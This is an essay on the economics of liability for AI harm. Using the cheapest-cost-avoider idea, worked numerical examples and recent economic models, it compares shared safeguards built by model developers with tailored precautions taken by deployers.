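# Shared Developer Safeguards versus Tailored Deployer Precautions: Who Can Prevent AI Harm Most Cheaply

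## The question and the concepts it needs

In the economic analysis of law, the cheapest cost avoider is the party that can most cheaply reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a federal appeals judge, developed the idea in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Courts and legislators can use it to decide who should pay for an accident that more than one party could have prevented. This question arises with AI products because two kinds of firm are usually involved, and both can take precautions, though rarely the same ones. A developer trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. A deployer builds that model into a product or uses it in its own business.

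Suppose a software supplier builds a tool that summarises doctors' notes for a clinic, using a general model rented from a developer. A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the patient receives penicillin. The developer could have trained the model to stick more closely to its source text, tested it for omissions across many types of document, or added filters to catch faulty output. The supplier could have validated the tool on real clinical notes, required a clinician to check each summary, and monitored errors closely enough to notice that summaries kept omitting allergies.

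*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions of safety work. Upstream work evaluates and adjusts the model, whatever people later use it for. Downstream work starts from a hazard in one setting, traces its possible causes, and ends in a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe there. The paper's example is a humanoid robot, which needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person in a care home, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

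The same paper describes how hard it is to make a component safe without knowing where it will be used. Some engineering standards allow a safety analysis of a part on its own, such as an electric motor that might drive one wheel of a car or a whole axle. In the experience of McDermid and colleagues, analysts then have to work through every arrangement a carmaker might choose, which is more complex than analysing one actual car. A model developer faces the same problem, with far more possible arrangements. But the developer can build a shared safeguard, a precaution that covers many deployments at once. A deployer can build a tailored precaution, fitted to its own users, data and risks, but the next deployer has to build its own.

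### Adding up the costs

A precaution is anything a party does to make harm less likely or less severe. Its cost includes money, staff time and lost usefulness. If the developer's filter blocks a legitimate note about an overdose because it mentions dangerous doses, that false refusal is part of the filter's cost. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected harm of 10.

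The usual aim in this field is to make the sum of the two as small as possible. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, calls that sum total social costs and illustrates it with an accident that causes a loss of 100:

| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected loss | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Spending on care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
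| Sum of the two costs | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care is the best choice because moving up from none costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while the next step costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2. In symbols, if *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm, the goal is to minimise *x + p(x)h*. Some accidents are therefore not worth preventing, which is an uncomfortable conclusion when the person at risk is a patient with an allergy. Shavell sets aside fairness and the distribution of wealth to keep the analysis clear, but a legislator can take them into account. The cheapest avoider may not be the party people consider most blameworthy.

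### Calabresi's test

Calabresi's approach is for the more common case in which courts do not know every cost in such a table, and so cannot simply order the right precaution. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) aim for the "lowest sum of accident costs and of costs of avoiding accidents". When nobody is certain whether an activity is worth its risks, they would put the cost on the party best placed to judge. For accidents, this suggests the party that can avoid them most cheaply. If it is also unclear who that is, they would put the cost on whoever can most easily correct a mistaken choice through the market, by paying the actual cheapest avoider to act.

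That fallback matters for the clinic if a court makes the supplier pay for a fault the developer could have fixed for less. The supplier already has a contract with the developer, so unlike a patient who had to bear the loss, it can offer more money for a more reliable model or switch to another developer.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) turned the idea into a test for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article. They contrast their test with the negligence formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. A court applying Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the loss multiplied by its probability, and finds the defendant negligent if the burden was smaller. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court decides only which party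 was in the better position to make that comparison and act on it.

The test considers both knowledge and the power to act on it, which different parties may hold. A developer may understand better than anyone why models drop facts from long documents, while only the supplier can insist that a clinician look at the output. In such cases, Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court weigh the parties' comparative advantages. They also repeat a definition from Calabresi's book, in which the accident costs are first placed on an arbitrary person. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe to change their behaviour.

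Placing liability on that party makes it bear the costs of both prevention and accidents. It will then spend on prevention as long as a further precaution saves more than it costs, and pay for the accidents that remain. This kind of liability does not imply that the party behaved badly.

A liability rule can prevent accidents and still waste money. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine an accident costing $100 that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who carelessly failed to protect himself recovered nothing. An injurer who knows this may skip the $5 precaution and leave the victim to spend $50. The accident is prevented, but for $45 more than necessary. The same waste can arise when an AI developer skips an inexpensive safeguard and leaves a deployer to take a more expensive precaution.

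Without bargaining costs, the firms would settle this by contract, whoever was initially liable. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022), Li, Faure and Havu doubt that AI supply chains come close to this condition, because the firms are separate legal entities with different amounts of information, and victims are sometimes strangers to all of them. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission used Calabresi's idea, recommending that losses fall on the cheapest cost avoiders or on those who can take out insurance most cheaply.

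Calabresi and Hirschoff propose a two-step arrangement for cases where a product injures a stranger. If the maker and the user of the product are both better placed than the victim to prevent the harm, the victim should generally recover from whichever of them he sues. That defendant can then bring the cheapest avoider into the case or claim the money back from it. On this view, the patient need not work out whether the software supplier or the model developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply, provided that the extra claim costs less than the gain it brings.

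A court also has to choose how broadly to ask who can prevent harm most cheaply. Calabresi and Cooper (1996), in *New Directions in Tort Law*, ask this about whole categories, such as users and producers, and criticise case-by-case inquiry as expensive. But a category can be too wide. "Deployers" includes both hospital software companies with clinical staff and a shop that has added a chatbot to its website, and the same answer is unlikely to suit both.

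### Alternative and joint precautions

The discussion so far has assumed that a precaution by one party is enough. *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* (Cirace, 1992) reports a scheme by Richard Posner, another judge and legal economist, in which this is true of only some accidents. In some, only one side can take care, as when a water company's main bursts and floods a house. In others, either side can, and the one able to do so more cheaply may be the plaintiff or the defendant. In the rest, the efficient solution requires care from both.

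Precautions are alternative when either party's precaution is enough to prevent the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, give the example of a person drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank, where one rescuer is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic's tool sometimes copies patients' home addresses into letters to outsiders, at an expected loss of 100 a year. A filter would cost the developer 20 or the supplier 35, and either filter would stop the leak. The lowest possible total cost is 20, when only the developer installs one. If both firms do, they spend 55, and the supplier's 35 prevents no additional loss.

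Joint precautions are those that both parties must take to reduce the harm. In the missing allergy example, suppose the developer can train the model to flag passages it may have summarised badly, at a cost of 20, and the supplier can have a clinician check the flagged passages, at a cost of 35. Neither measure works alone, because flags prevent nothing if nobody reads them, and the clinician does not know where to look without them. If the two together cut the expected loss from 100 to 10, the total cost, including that loss, is 65, compared with 100 if neither firm acts, 120 if only the developer acts, and 135 if only the supplier acts.

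In this case "who is the cheapest avoider?" has no useful answer, because the developer's step costs less but is wasted if taken alone. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa reserve the term for perfect substitutes, where once one party takes care, the best amount of care by the other is zero. In their notation, *x* and *y* are the two parties' spending and *l(x, y)* is the expected loss, so the total to minimise is *x + y + l(x, y)*. Care is joint if more of *x* makes *y* more productive, and alternative if it makes *y* less productive. Many real safeguards presumably fall between joint care and perfect substitutes, where a better model reduces the value of human review without removing it.

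Holding one firm liable can still work when precautions are joint, but that firm then has to organise the other's contribution as well as its own. A liable supplier would have to buy the flags from the developer. The result depends on the contract and on whether the supplier can tell good flags from bad ones. The law can also divide the loss between the firms. Calabresi and Cooper describe a long shift in American accident law from all-or-nothing rules toward splitting the loss, in which courts in effect compare how good a "safety pressure point" each party is.

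### Costs paid once and costs paid again

In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute argues for leaving liability with deployers. He was writing against a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when customers used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. A brokerage that uses a generic model has a compliance team and knows how it is using the tool. Solowey argues that legal advice about one known activity will usually cost less than a programme that guards against every possible violation.

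He is right that knowledge of the setting makes precautions cheaper. But the developer's programme covers every brokerage using the model, so its cost has to be compared with the total of all their advice bills, not with one firm's bill. The comparison also has to include how much harm each approach would prevent. Calabresi and Hirschoff make the point about safety devices in general, noting that a $100 device that prevents ten accidents of equal size costs $10 per accident prevented.

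The developer's $100 is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many products benefit. The deployers' bills are repeated costs, which recur with each new product or use. Shared safeguards tend to have fixed costs and tailored precautions tend to have repeated ones, so which is cheaper depends partly on the number of deployments. It also depends on the share of harm that a general safeguard misses.

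A party pays for a durable precaution once, and it keeps working however much the activity grows. Safety research is the main example, since a training method that stops models from dropping facts works as well on the millionth summary as on the first. Shared safeguards are not always durable. If a developer employs people to review suspicious outputs, the safeguard is shared, but its cost rises with every query. Developers are also not the only ones who can buy durable precautions. The clinic's supplier could redesign its screen once so that allergies always appear in the original wording, and the redesign would keep working as the clinic grew, whereas a clinician who checks summaries has to be paid for each one.

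### Cheapest today and cheapest later

Two questions about liability may have different answers: which precaution is cheaper with today's technology, and which liability rule will lead to cheaper precautions in future.

Calabresi and Hirschoff show that the cheapest avoider can change once the analysis allows technology to change. Their example is a product that very occasionally causes a user to lose a leg. A warning is little help, since users cannot tell whether they are among the few at risk. With the product as it stands, the manufacturer seems no better placed than users to prevent the injury. Over a longer period the manufacturer is better placed, because it can develop a safer product or a test that identifies the people at risk, which users cannot do.

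The cheapest avoider can change again if the manufacturer produces a good test and sells it with the product. Users may then become the cheapest avoiders, at least when the product is a cosmetic with plenty of substitutes. When the product is a drug that is a patient's only hope of survival, the patient cannot make use of the knowledge, and the manufacturer remains the better bearer of the loss. Calabresi and Hirschoff add that encouraging research need not be the basic purpose of strict liability. They also concede that the burden of liability might drive some drug companies out of business or reduce their output, but they would rather address this with subsidies than by denying liability.

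The two aims can conflict. Anderson's *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* uses the old example of a railway whose engines throw sparks onto a farmer's crops. Suppose the best long-run solution is a sparkless engine, but while the sparking engines run, the cheapest protection is for the farmer to leave a gap between the track and the crops. If a court holds the railway liable for its choice of engine, the farmer can expect compensation and has no reason to leave a gap. If the court takes the engines as given, the farmer leaves the gap and the railway has no reason to buy better engines.

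A court that took today's models as given would push the clinic's supplier toward human review but give the developer little reason to fix the omissions. If the court instead blamed the developer for not having built a better model, suppliers might cut back on review in the meantime. Anderson doubts that any general theory can settle how far back a court should look. He concludes that the best combination of rules depends on which precautions are available in the short and long run for each kind of accident, and on how the markets concerned are structured.

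## Theory: comparing one shared safeguard with many tailored ones

A little algebra shows how many deployments make a shared safeguard cheaper than tailored precautions, and when no number is enough.

### The break-even number

Suppose *N* deployments run on the same model, and each would cause expected harm *H* a year if nobody took precautions. The developer can pay *F* for a shared safeguard that removes a share *s* of the harm in every deployment. The safeguard's false refusals cost each deployment *k*. Alternatively, each deployer can pay *c* for a tailored precaution that removes a larger share *t*. For simplicity, all deployments are alike and all costs fall in the same year.

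With the shared safeguard alone, the total cost is *F* + *Nk* + *N*(1 − *s*)*H*, which adds up the safeguard, the false refusals and the harm that gets through. With tailored precautions alone, it is *Nc* + *N*(1 − *t*)*H*. Setting the two equal and solving for *N* gives the break-even number:

*N*\* = *F* / (*c* − (*t* − *s*)*H* − *k*)

The denominator is each deployment's net saving from relying on the shared safeguard, which is the avoided cost *c* minus the costs of false refusals and of the extra harm a tailored precaution would have prevented. If it is positive, enough deployments will recover *F*. If it is zero or negative, the shared safeguard is not cheaper at any scale, because additional deployments either contribute nothing toward *F* or widen the gap.

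In an invented example, *F* = $20 million, *c* = $50,000, *k* = $5,000, *s* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.8. If *H* is $100,000, a deployment that relies on the shared safeguard saves $50,000 but loses $5,000 to false refusals and $20,000 to extra harm. The net saving is $25,000, so 800 deployments repay the $20 million. The net saving shrinks as *H* rises and reaches zero at *H* = $225,000.

With 10,000 deployments, the costs per deployment are:

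| | *H* = $100,000 | *H* = $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Shared safeguard only | $47,000 | $407,000 |
| Tailored precautions only | $70,000 | $250,000 |
| Both | $65,000 | $137,000 |

The last row assumes that the two precautions fail independently. The shared safeguard misses 40% of the harm and the tailored one misses 20% of that, so 8% gets through.

At the lower stakes, the shared safeguard should be used alone, because adding a tailored precaution would cost $50,000 and remove only $32,000 of harm. At the higher stakes, the same $50,000 removes $320,000 of harm, so the tailored precaution is worth adding. The break-even point is *H* = $156,250.

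In the high-stakes case, the break-even formula's denominator is negative, which means only that the shared safeguard is worse than tailored precautions as a replacement for them. As an addition to them, it costs $7,000 per deployment and removes another $120,000 of harm, and it would be worth adding with as few as 174 deployments.

Real deployments differ in their stakes, which affects what the law should require of them. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 are low-stakes products like a shop's chatbot, and 1,000 are high-stakes products like the clinic's summary tool. If everyone uses the shared safeguard and only the 1,000 add tailored precautions, the total is $560 million. It rises to $722 million if all 10,000 are required to add them, and to $830 million if none are.

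### How much the two precautions overlap

The assumption that the two safeguards fail independently is convenient but may well be wrong. If the shared safeguard catches only harm that the tailored one also catches, the two together cost $257,000 per deployment at *H* = $1 million, slightly more than the tailored one alone. If each catches everything the other misses, no harm gets through and the cost is $57,000.

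Different AI systems may make some of the same mistakes. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and decision-making characteristics. A deployer that checks one company's model with another company's model may therefore get less protection than it expects. A clinician who reads the summary is likely to make different mistakes from the models.

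When the stakes are high, the shared safeguard can still be worth adding despite heavy overlap. It costs $7,000 per deployment, so with $1 million of harm at stake, it pays for itself if it prevents just 0.7% of that harm beyond what the tailored precaution would have caught. At *H* = $100,000, adding the tailored precaution to the shared safeguard cannot pay, even if the two miss entirely different harms, because it costs $50,000 and the shared safeguard leaves only $40,000 of harm to prevent.

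### What a model cannot know

The formula treats *s* and *k* as fixed, but a developer can trade one for the other. A stricter filter catches more harm but also refuses more legitimate requests. How favorable this tradeoff is depends on whether the model has enough information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that it usually does not. Their first example is phishing, where a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the person asking for the email need not show the model. A developer determined to prevent phishing would have to stop the model from writing emails at all.

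Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. This could be effective. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did.

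In the terms used here, a developer without context can raise *s* only by raising *k*. For emails, a high *s* would cause so many false refusals that the product would be nearly useless. But *k* is not always so large. A developer cannot determine whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so it has to allow all such images or refuse them all. Many refuse them all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as a worthwhile trade. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse imagery. They limit the argument mainly to misuse, saying that it applies less strongly to accidents and bias.

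Their preferred defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, work where attackers use the output. These defences usually belong to the recipient's side rather than to the developer or the deployer. A firm that sells a writing assistant may know no more about the link than the developer does. The phishing example therefore shows that *s* is low, but not that *t* is any higher.

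Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest requiring whoever hosts the model to monitor and report misuse, citing the least-cost-avoider principle. A host can review hundreds of queries from one account, which reveal far more about intent than any single request.

The case for a central fix starts from human error. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) describes a military aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake. The manufacturer solved the problem by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Being careful on any one landing takes little effort, but over thousands of landings someone will slip. The redesign cost almost nothing, didn't hinder pilots and spared them the constant effort.

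Wentworth extends the argument to deliberate misuse. If a product is widely available, some people are certain to abuse it, and he thinks only the manufacturer can realistically prevent this across all users. He would therefore usually hold the manufacturer liable. A reader replying to his essay accepts the argument for mistakes but not for malice. A single design change spares all users from having to be constantly careful, but a malicious user can study the design and work around it, while the manufacturer cannot respond to each attempt.

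That distinction does much to reconcile the two essays. A model that drops allergies from summaries is like the badly designed lever. The omission is a mistake in every clinic, nobody is trying to cause it, and one repair helps them all. Honest deployers can also give the model context it lacks, such as that it is working for a hospital, which should reduce false refusals, whereas an attacker will leave out whatever is incriminating. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor along similar lines, arguing that some precautions belong in the model and others in the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

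### Pooling tailored precautions

So far each deployer has paid the whole of *c* itself. But deployers in the same line of business need similar precautions, so a specialist vendor can design one precaution and sell it to all of them. If the design costs *G*, fitting it to each customer costs *a*, and *M* customers buy it, the vendor can cover its costs by charging each customer *G*/*M* + *a*.

Suppose a vendor spends $1 million developing a tool that checks medical summaries, sells it to 50 suppliers like the clinic's, and spends another $10,000 fitting it to each one's software. The vendor can cover its costs by charging each supplier $30,000, compared with the $50,000 each would have spent alone.

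If every sector had such a vendor, the saving from relying on the shared safeguard at *H* = $100,000 would fall from $25,000 to $5,000 per deployment, and the break-even number would rise from 800 to 4,000. At a price of $25,000, there would be no break-even number. With 10,000 deployments, the cheapest arrangement would become using both precautions, at $45,000 per deployment instead of $47,000 for the shared safeguard alone. Pooling can therefore justify tailored precautions in products whose stakes were previously too low.

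Insurers can pool knowledge in a similar way. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee that insurance imposes performance standards on the firms it covers (Kalinich 2025, *Guardrails and Growth*). An insurer that covers hundreds of clinics can learn from their claims which checks work, while a single clinic may have too few accidents to learn much from them.

A vendor's product is likely to fit each customer less closely than one built in-house, and a small loss of fit can cancel the benefit. If *t* falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in the example, using both precautions costs $49,000, and the shared safeguard alone is again the cheapest choice.

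A developer may also be able to reduce *c* directly, for example by training the model to flag doubtful passages so that the clinician has less to read. Saving $10,000 in each of 10,000 deployments would be worth $100 million, five times the cost of the shared safeguard in the example. *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution* (Dharmapala and Hoffmann, 2002) studies effects of this kind between strangers. One example is the driver of a tall sport utility vehicle, who sees the road better but makes it harder for the driver behind to see. The paper shows that when only one side suffers the accident losses, none of the standard liability rules leads both sides to take the right amount of care. The rules can shift accident losses from one party to the other, but they don't let anyone recover precaution costs. A developer, unlike a stranger on the road, can charge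 its customers for the flags.

### When everything fails at once

Expected costs leave out how losses are spread over time. If 10,000 deployments each have a 1% chance every year of losing $100,000, the expected total loss is $10 million a year, whether the deployments fail separately or all together.

Suppose 10,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure causes a $100,000 loss. If they fail independently, about 100 fail in a typical year, for a total loss of about $10 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total tends to be from the average, is $100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $1 million, so nearly every year's losses fall between $7 million and $13 million. If a single fault in a shared component instead makes all 10,000 fail at once, there is on average no loss in 99 years out of 100 and a $1 billion loss in the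 other. The standard deviation is then $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99.5 million.

Pooling through vendors falls in between. If 200 vendors each serve 50 deployments, and each vendor's customers fail together but independently of other vendors' customers, the standard deviation is about $7 million.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two deployments' failures raises the standard deviation from $1 million to about $10 million. It is therefore hard to avoid common failure by spreading deployments over several developers. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) draws this conclusion for insurance brokers from the Zurich and St. Gallen research.

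The timing of losses matters much more because firms can go bankrupt, which weakens the effect of liability. Suppose the developer is liable for all the losses and has $200 million in assets and no insurance. If failures are independent, it pays about $10 million every year, so it would spend $5 million a year on a fix that prevented them. If the failures happen simultaneously, it can never pay more than $200 million, so its expected bill is 1% of that, or $2 million a year. It would then turn down the same fix, although the expected harm to others is still $10 million a year.

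Making deployers liable would deal with part of this problem. Each would face a bill of $100,000, which most could probably pay, but they could not repair the shared fault. The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply may not be the party best able to bear it. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara et al., 2016) divides the cheapest cost avoider into six roles, including the cheapest risk avoider and the best risk bearer. It finds that splitting residual liability, the responsibility for losses that remain when everyone has taken due care, can work better than putting it all on one side. Its model has an injurer and a victim, so it fits two firms in a supply chain only loosely.

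Insurance would normally cover the gap between what a firm owes and what it can pay, but it works best when losses occur separately. Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. They could not absorb an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warns that such losses are also hard to model with existing methods, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Some insurers want to avoid AI risks altogether. WR Berkley, for example, proposed excluding any claim that results from the use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks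 from corporate policies*.

A shared safeguard can still be a good purchase. Suppose one halves the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.5%, but the remaining failures all happen together. The expected loss still falls from $10 million to $5 million, but somebody needs to be able to pay for a very bad year. Simultaneous failures can also do more damage than the same number of separate ones. A clinic whose software fails can send patients elsewhere, but not if every clinic's software has failed on the same day.

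### Relying on a single cheapest avoider

The comparisons above assume someone knows all the figures. But a developer may not know what a precaution would cost a given deployer, and the deployer may know even less about the developer. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study what happens when a court still puts the whole loss on whichever party had the cheaper precaution.

Their model has two strangers, either of whom can prevent an accident completely. Each knows its own cost of prevention but not the other's. If neither acts, a court later discovers both costs and makes the party with the lower cost pay for the harm. If one party takes care, the other also avoids liability, so each is tempted to leave it to the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the result a "tragedy of common safety", because safety here is like a common pasture that nobody has enough reason to maintain.

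An invented example shows how this can happen. A harm of 100 will occur unless the developer or the supplier installs a filter. The developer's filter would cost 55. The supplier's would cost either 20 or 80, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which.

If the supplier's cost is 20, a court would hold the supplier liable, so it installs the filter. If its cost is 80, a court would hold the developer liable, so the supplier does nothing. The developer therefore has a one-half chance of paying 100. This expected cost of 50 is less than the 55 its own filter would cost, so it does nothing either. The harm occurs half the time, although either firm could have prevented it for less than 100. The expected total cost is 60, compared with 50 under a rule that always made the supplier act.

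Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa use a different example, in which each party's cost is equally likely to be anything between zero and the size of the harm. With a harm of 100, they calculate that each party acts only if its cost is below about 38, when the best cut-off is 50. This overstates the problem because they multiply the chance that the other party fails to act by the chance that its cost is higher, as if the two were unrelated, when a party fails to act because its cost is high.

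Suppose one party has a cost of 45 and the other acts only if its cost is below 38. If the first party does nothing, it will be liable whenever the other's cost is above 45, a 55% chance. Its expected liability is therefore 55, so it prefers to spend the 45. Once the calculation accounts for this, the cut-off rises to 50 and the shortfall disappears. The tragedy can still occur when the two parties' costs follow different patterns, as in the filter example and as is likely for a developer and a deployer.

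Their remedy is to fine each party for failing to take care, whether or not an accident follows. Each party then compares its own cost of taking care with its own fine and gains nothing from the other's efforts. This part of the argument does not depend on the faulty step. A regulator would need to know the general range of costs on each side, but not what any particular firm would have to spend. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that the regulator they describe is ideal and not captured by industry. Another drawback is that the fines replace liability when two firms could have prevented the harm, so the patient bears the loss unless insurance covers it.

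The paper also considers parties that act in turn, which is closer to AI products, since the developer usually finishes its model before the deployer builds on it. Under the old doctrine of last clear chance, the last party able to prevent an accident bears the whole loss, so the second party always takes care and the first never does. With the same evenly spread costs, this prevents every accident at an average cost of 50. The best arrangement also prevents every accident, but at an average cost of 37.5, because the first party acts whenever its own cost is below 50 and the second party acts otherwise. A law that left everything to deployers because they come last could waste money in the same way, even if no patient came to harm.

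How far these results apply to AI depends on what the two firms know about each other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa mostly leave out parties who have a contract, because such parties will probably learn each other's costs. That may be true of a hospital group that negotiates its terms with a developer, but it is less likely for a small shop that accepts the same standard terms online as thousands of other customers.

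## Theory: how developers and deployers respond to each other

The break-even formula treats each side's precautions as fixed. But a deployer that receives a safer model can do less safety work, and a developer that expects deployers to do that work may do less too. Two recent economic models describe these responses. In one, developers do too little because they collect only part of the value of their safety work. In the other, a safety rule for deployers can make products less safe.

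### A developer with a hundred customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to *m* competing deployers. In the paper's example, the deployers are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses money through a damaged reputation or a fine.

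Both sides can make such accidents rarer with more safety training. The developer moves first and does *n* units of work. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency adds *k* units of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's effective safety is

*k* + *n*^ρ

where ρ is transferability, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much of the developer's general safety work remains useful in the agency's particular task. At ρ = 0.5, *n*^ρ is the square root of *n*, so 100 units of the developer's work are worth 10 of an agency's own, and 400 units are worth 20. The count starts at *n* = 1, which stands for the model's safety before any extra training and costs nothing.

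Each agency has a target level of safety, beyond which another unit would cost more than it saves in accidents. If the developer supplies less than the target, the agency adds the rest; otherwise it adds nothing. Up to the target, the two sides' precautions are substitutes, so each unit of safety the developer supplies reduces what each agency must add by one unit.

This makes the best division of work easy to calculate. Let λₚ be the cost of a unit of work to the developer and λ its cost to an agency. The developer's work costs about λₚ*n* and saves the agencies *m*λ*n*^ρ between them. The difference is largest when one more unit upstream costs exactly what it saves downstream, which happens at

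*n* = (*m*ρλ / λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

This is Tsoy's formula for the developer's jointly optimal investment, as long as the deployers still do some of the work themselves. With 100 agencies, equal unit costs and ρ = 0.5, it gives *n* = 50² = 2,500, which replaces 50 units of work at each agency. If each agency's target is 80 units, each adds the remaining 30 itself. Across all 100 agencies, the developer's 2,500 units replace 5,000 units of work.

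The answer is very sensitive to ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the best *n* is only about 13, which is worth about 1.3 units to each agency, including the 1 unit that was there before the extra training. Having 10,000 agencies instead of 100 raises this to only about 2.2 units. With 10,000 agencies and ρ = 0.5, each would get 5,000 units, far above the target of 80, so the developer should do all the work. Tsoy takes the expression *n*^ρ from a theoretical result about training on one task's data for use in another, not from measurements of real models, so neither 0.5 nor 0.1 is an estimate.

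### Why the developer stops early

Left to itself, the developer will choose less than 2,500, because it pays for its safety work before negotiating a fee. The developer and each agency then split what the agency gains from using the model instead of doing without it, according to their bargaining power. With equal power and a flat subscription fee, the developer gets half of whatever its work saves the agency. It invests as if those savings were half as large, so it chooses *n* = 25² = 625, worth 25 units to each agency.

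With a target of 80, the possibilities look like this:

| | *n* | Each agency's work | Effective safety | Total work paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does no extra work | 1 | 79 | 80 | 7,900 |
| Developer chooses for itself | 625 | 55 | 80 | 6,124 |
| Joint optimum | 2,500 | 30 | 80 | 5,499 |

Safety is the same in every row because the agencies do whatever the developer leaves undone, so a regulator who looked only at accident rates would see nothing wrong. But the 100 agencies each do 25 units of work that the developer could have done for all of them. If the developer did 1,875 more units of work, the agencies would do 2,500 fewer in total.

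The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each one bargains alone, which Tsoy calls a collective-action problem. One remedy is a legal requirement. If the law required 2,500 units, the agencies would be 1,250 better off after paying higher fees, while the developer would be 625 worse off. Alternatively, a subsidy covering half the developer's safety costs would lead it to choose 2,500 units voluntarily. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of such a subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit.

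How the developer charges also matters. A fee per token, the unit of text that a model processes, raises an agency's cost of serving each customer. The agency then loses business to its rivals, so each dollar it pays the developer costs it more than a dollar. Tsoy rates the similarity of the agencies' services from 0 to 1. At a similarity of 0.5, a dollar in token fees costs an agency about $1.32, which leaves less for the developer to collect. The developer then does only about 360 units of safety work, worth 19 to each agency.

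When the agencies' target is low, fee bargaining can reduce safety as well as waste money. Suppose the target is 20, similarity is still 0.5, accident costs are inversely proportional to effective safety, and the fee is again a subscription. The developer then does about 464 units, which gives each agency effective safety of 21.5. The level that maximises the combined benefit to firms and customers is about 25, but no agency adds any safety of its own because 21.5 is already above its target.

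Competition pushes the agencies in the opposite direction. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so it gains far more from safety than the industry does. With 100 agencies and a similarity of 0.5, a small cut in one agency's unit cost is worth 34 times as much to that agency as to the industry. Tsoy therefore finds that deployers do more safety work than would maximise industry profit. This is not necessarily too much, because industry profit leaves out any harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for.

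### A floor that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor. In the simplest version of their model, one developer brings a product to some level of safety and one deployer can then raise it. Buyers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals the final level of safety. The firms split this revenue equally, and each pays the square of what it contributes. If the developer contributes *x* and the deployer adds *y*, their gains are

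developer: (*x* + *y*)/2 − *x*²

deployer: (*x* + *y*)/2 − *y*²

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 to safety, because any further contribution would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each firm gains 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires deployers to sell products with a safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the current 0.50. If the developer contributes nothing, the deployer has to supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. It stays, because its half of the revenue (0.245) exceeds its costs (0.240). The developer also receives 0.245 and has no costs, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it had before. It therefore cuts its contribution from 0.25 to 0, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

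The developer had no reason to do this before the rule. An unregulated deployer adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so a developer that contributed nothing would have had a product at 0.25 and gained only 0.125. The rule guarantees that the deployer will make up the difference.

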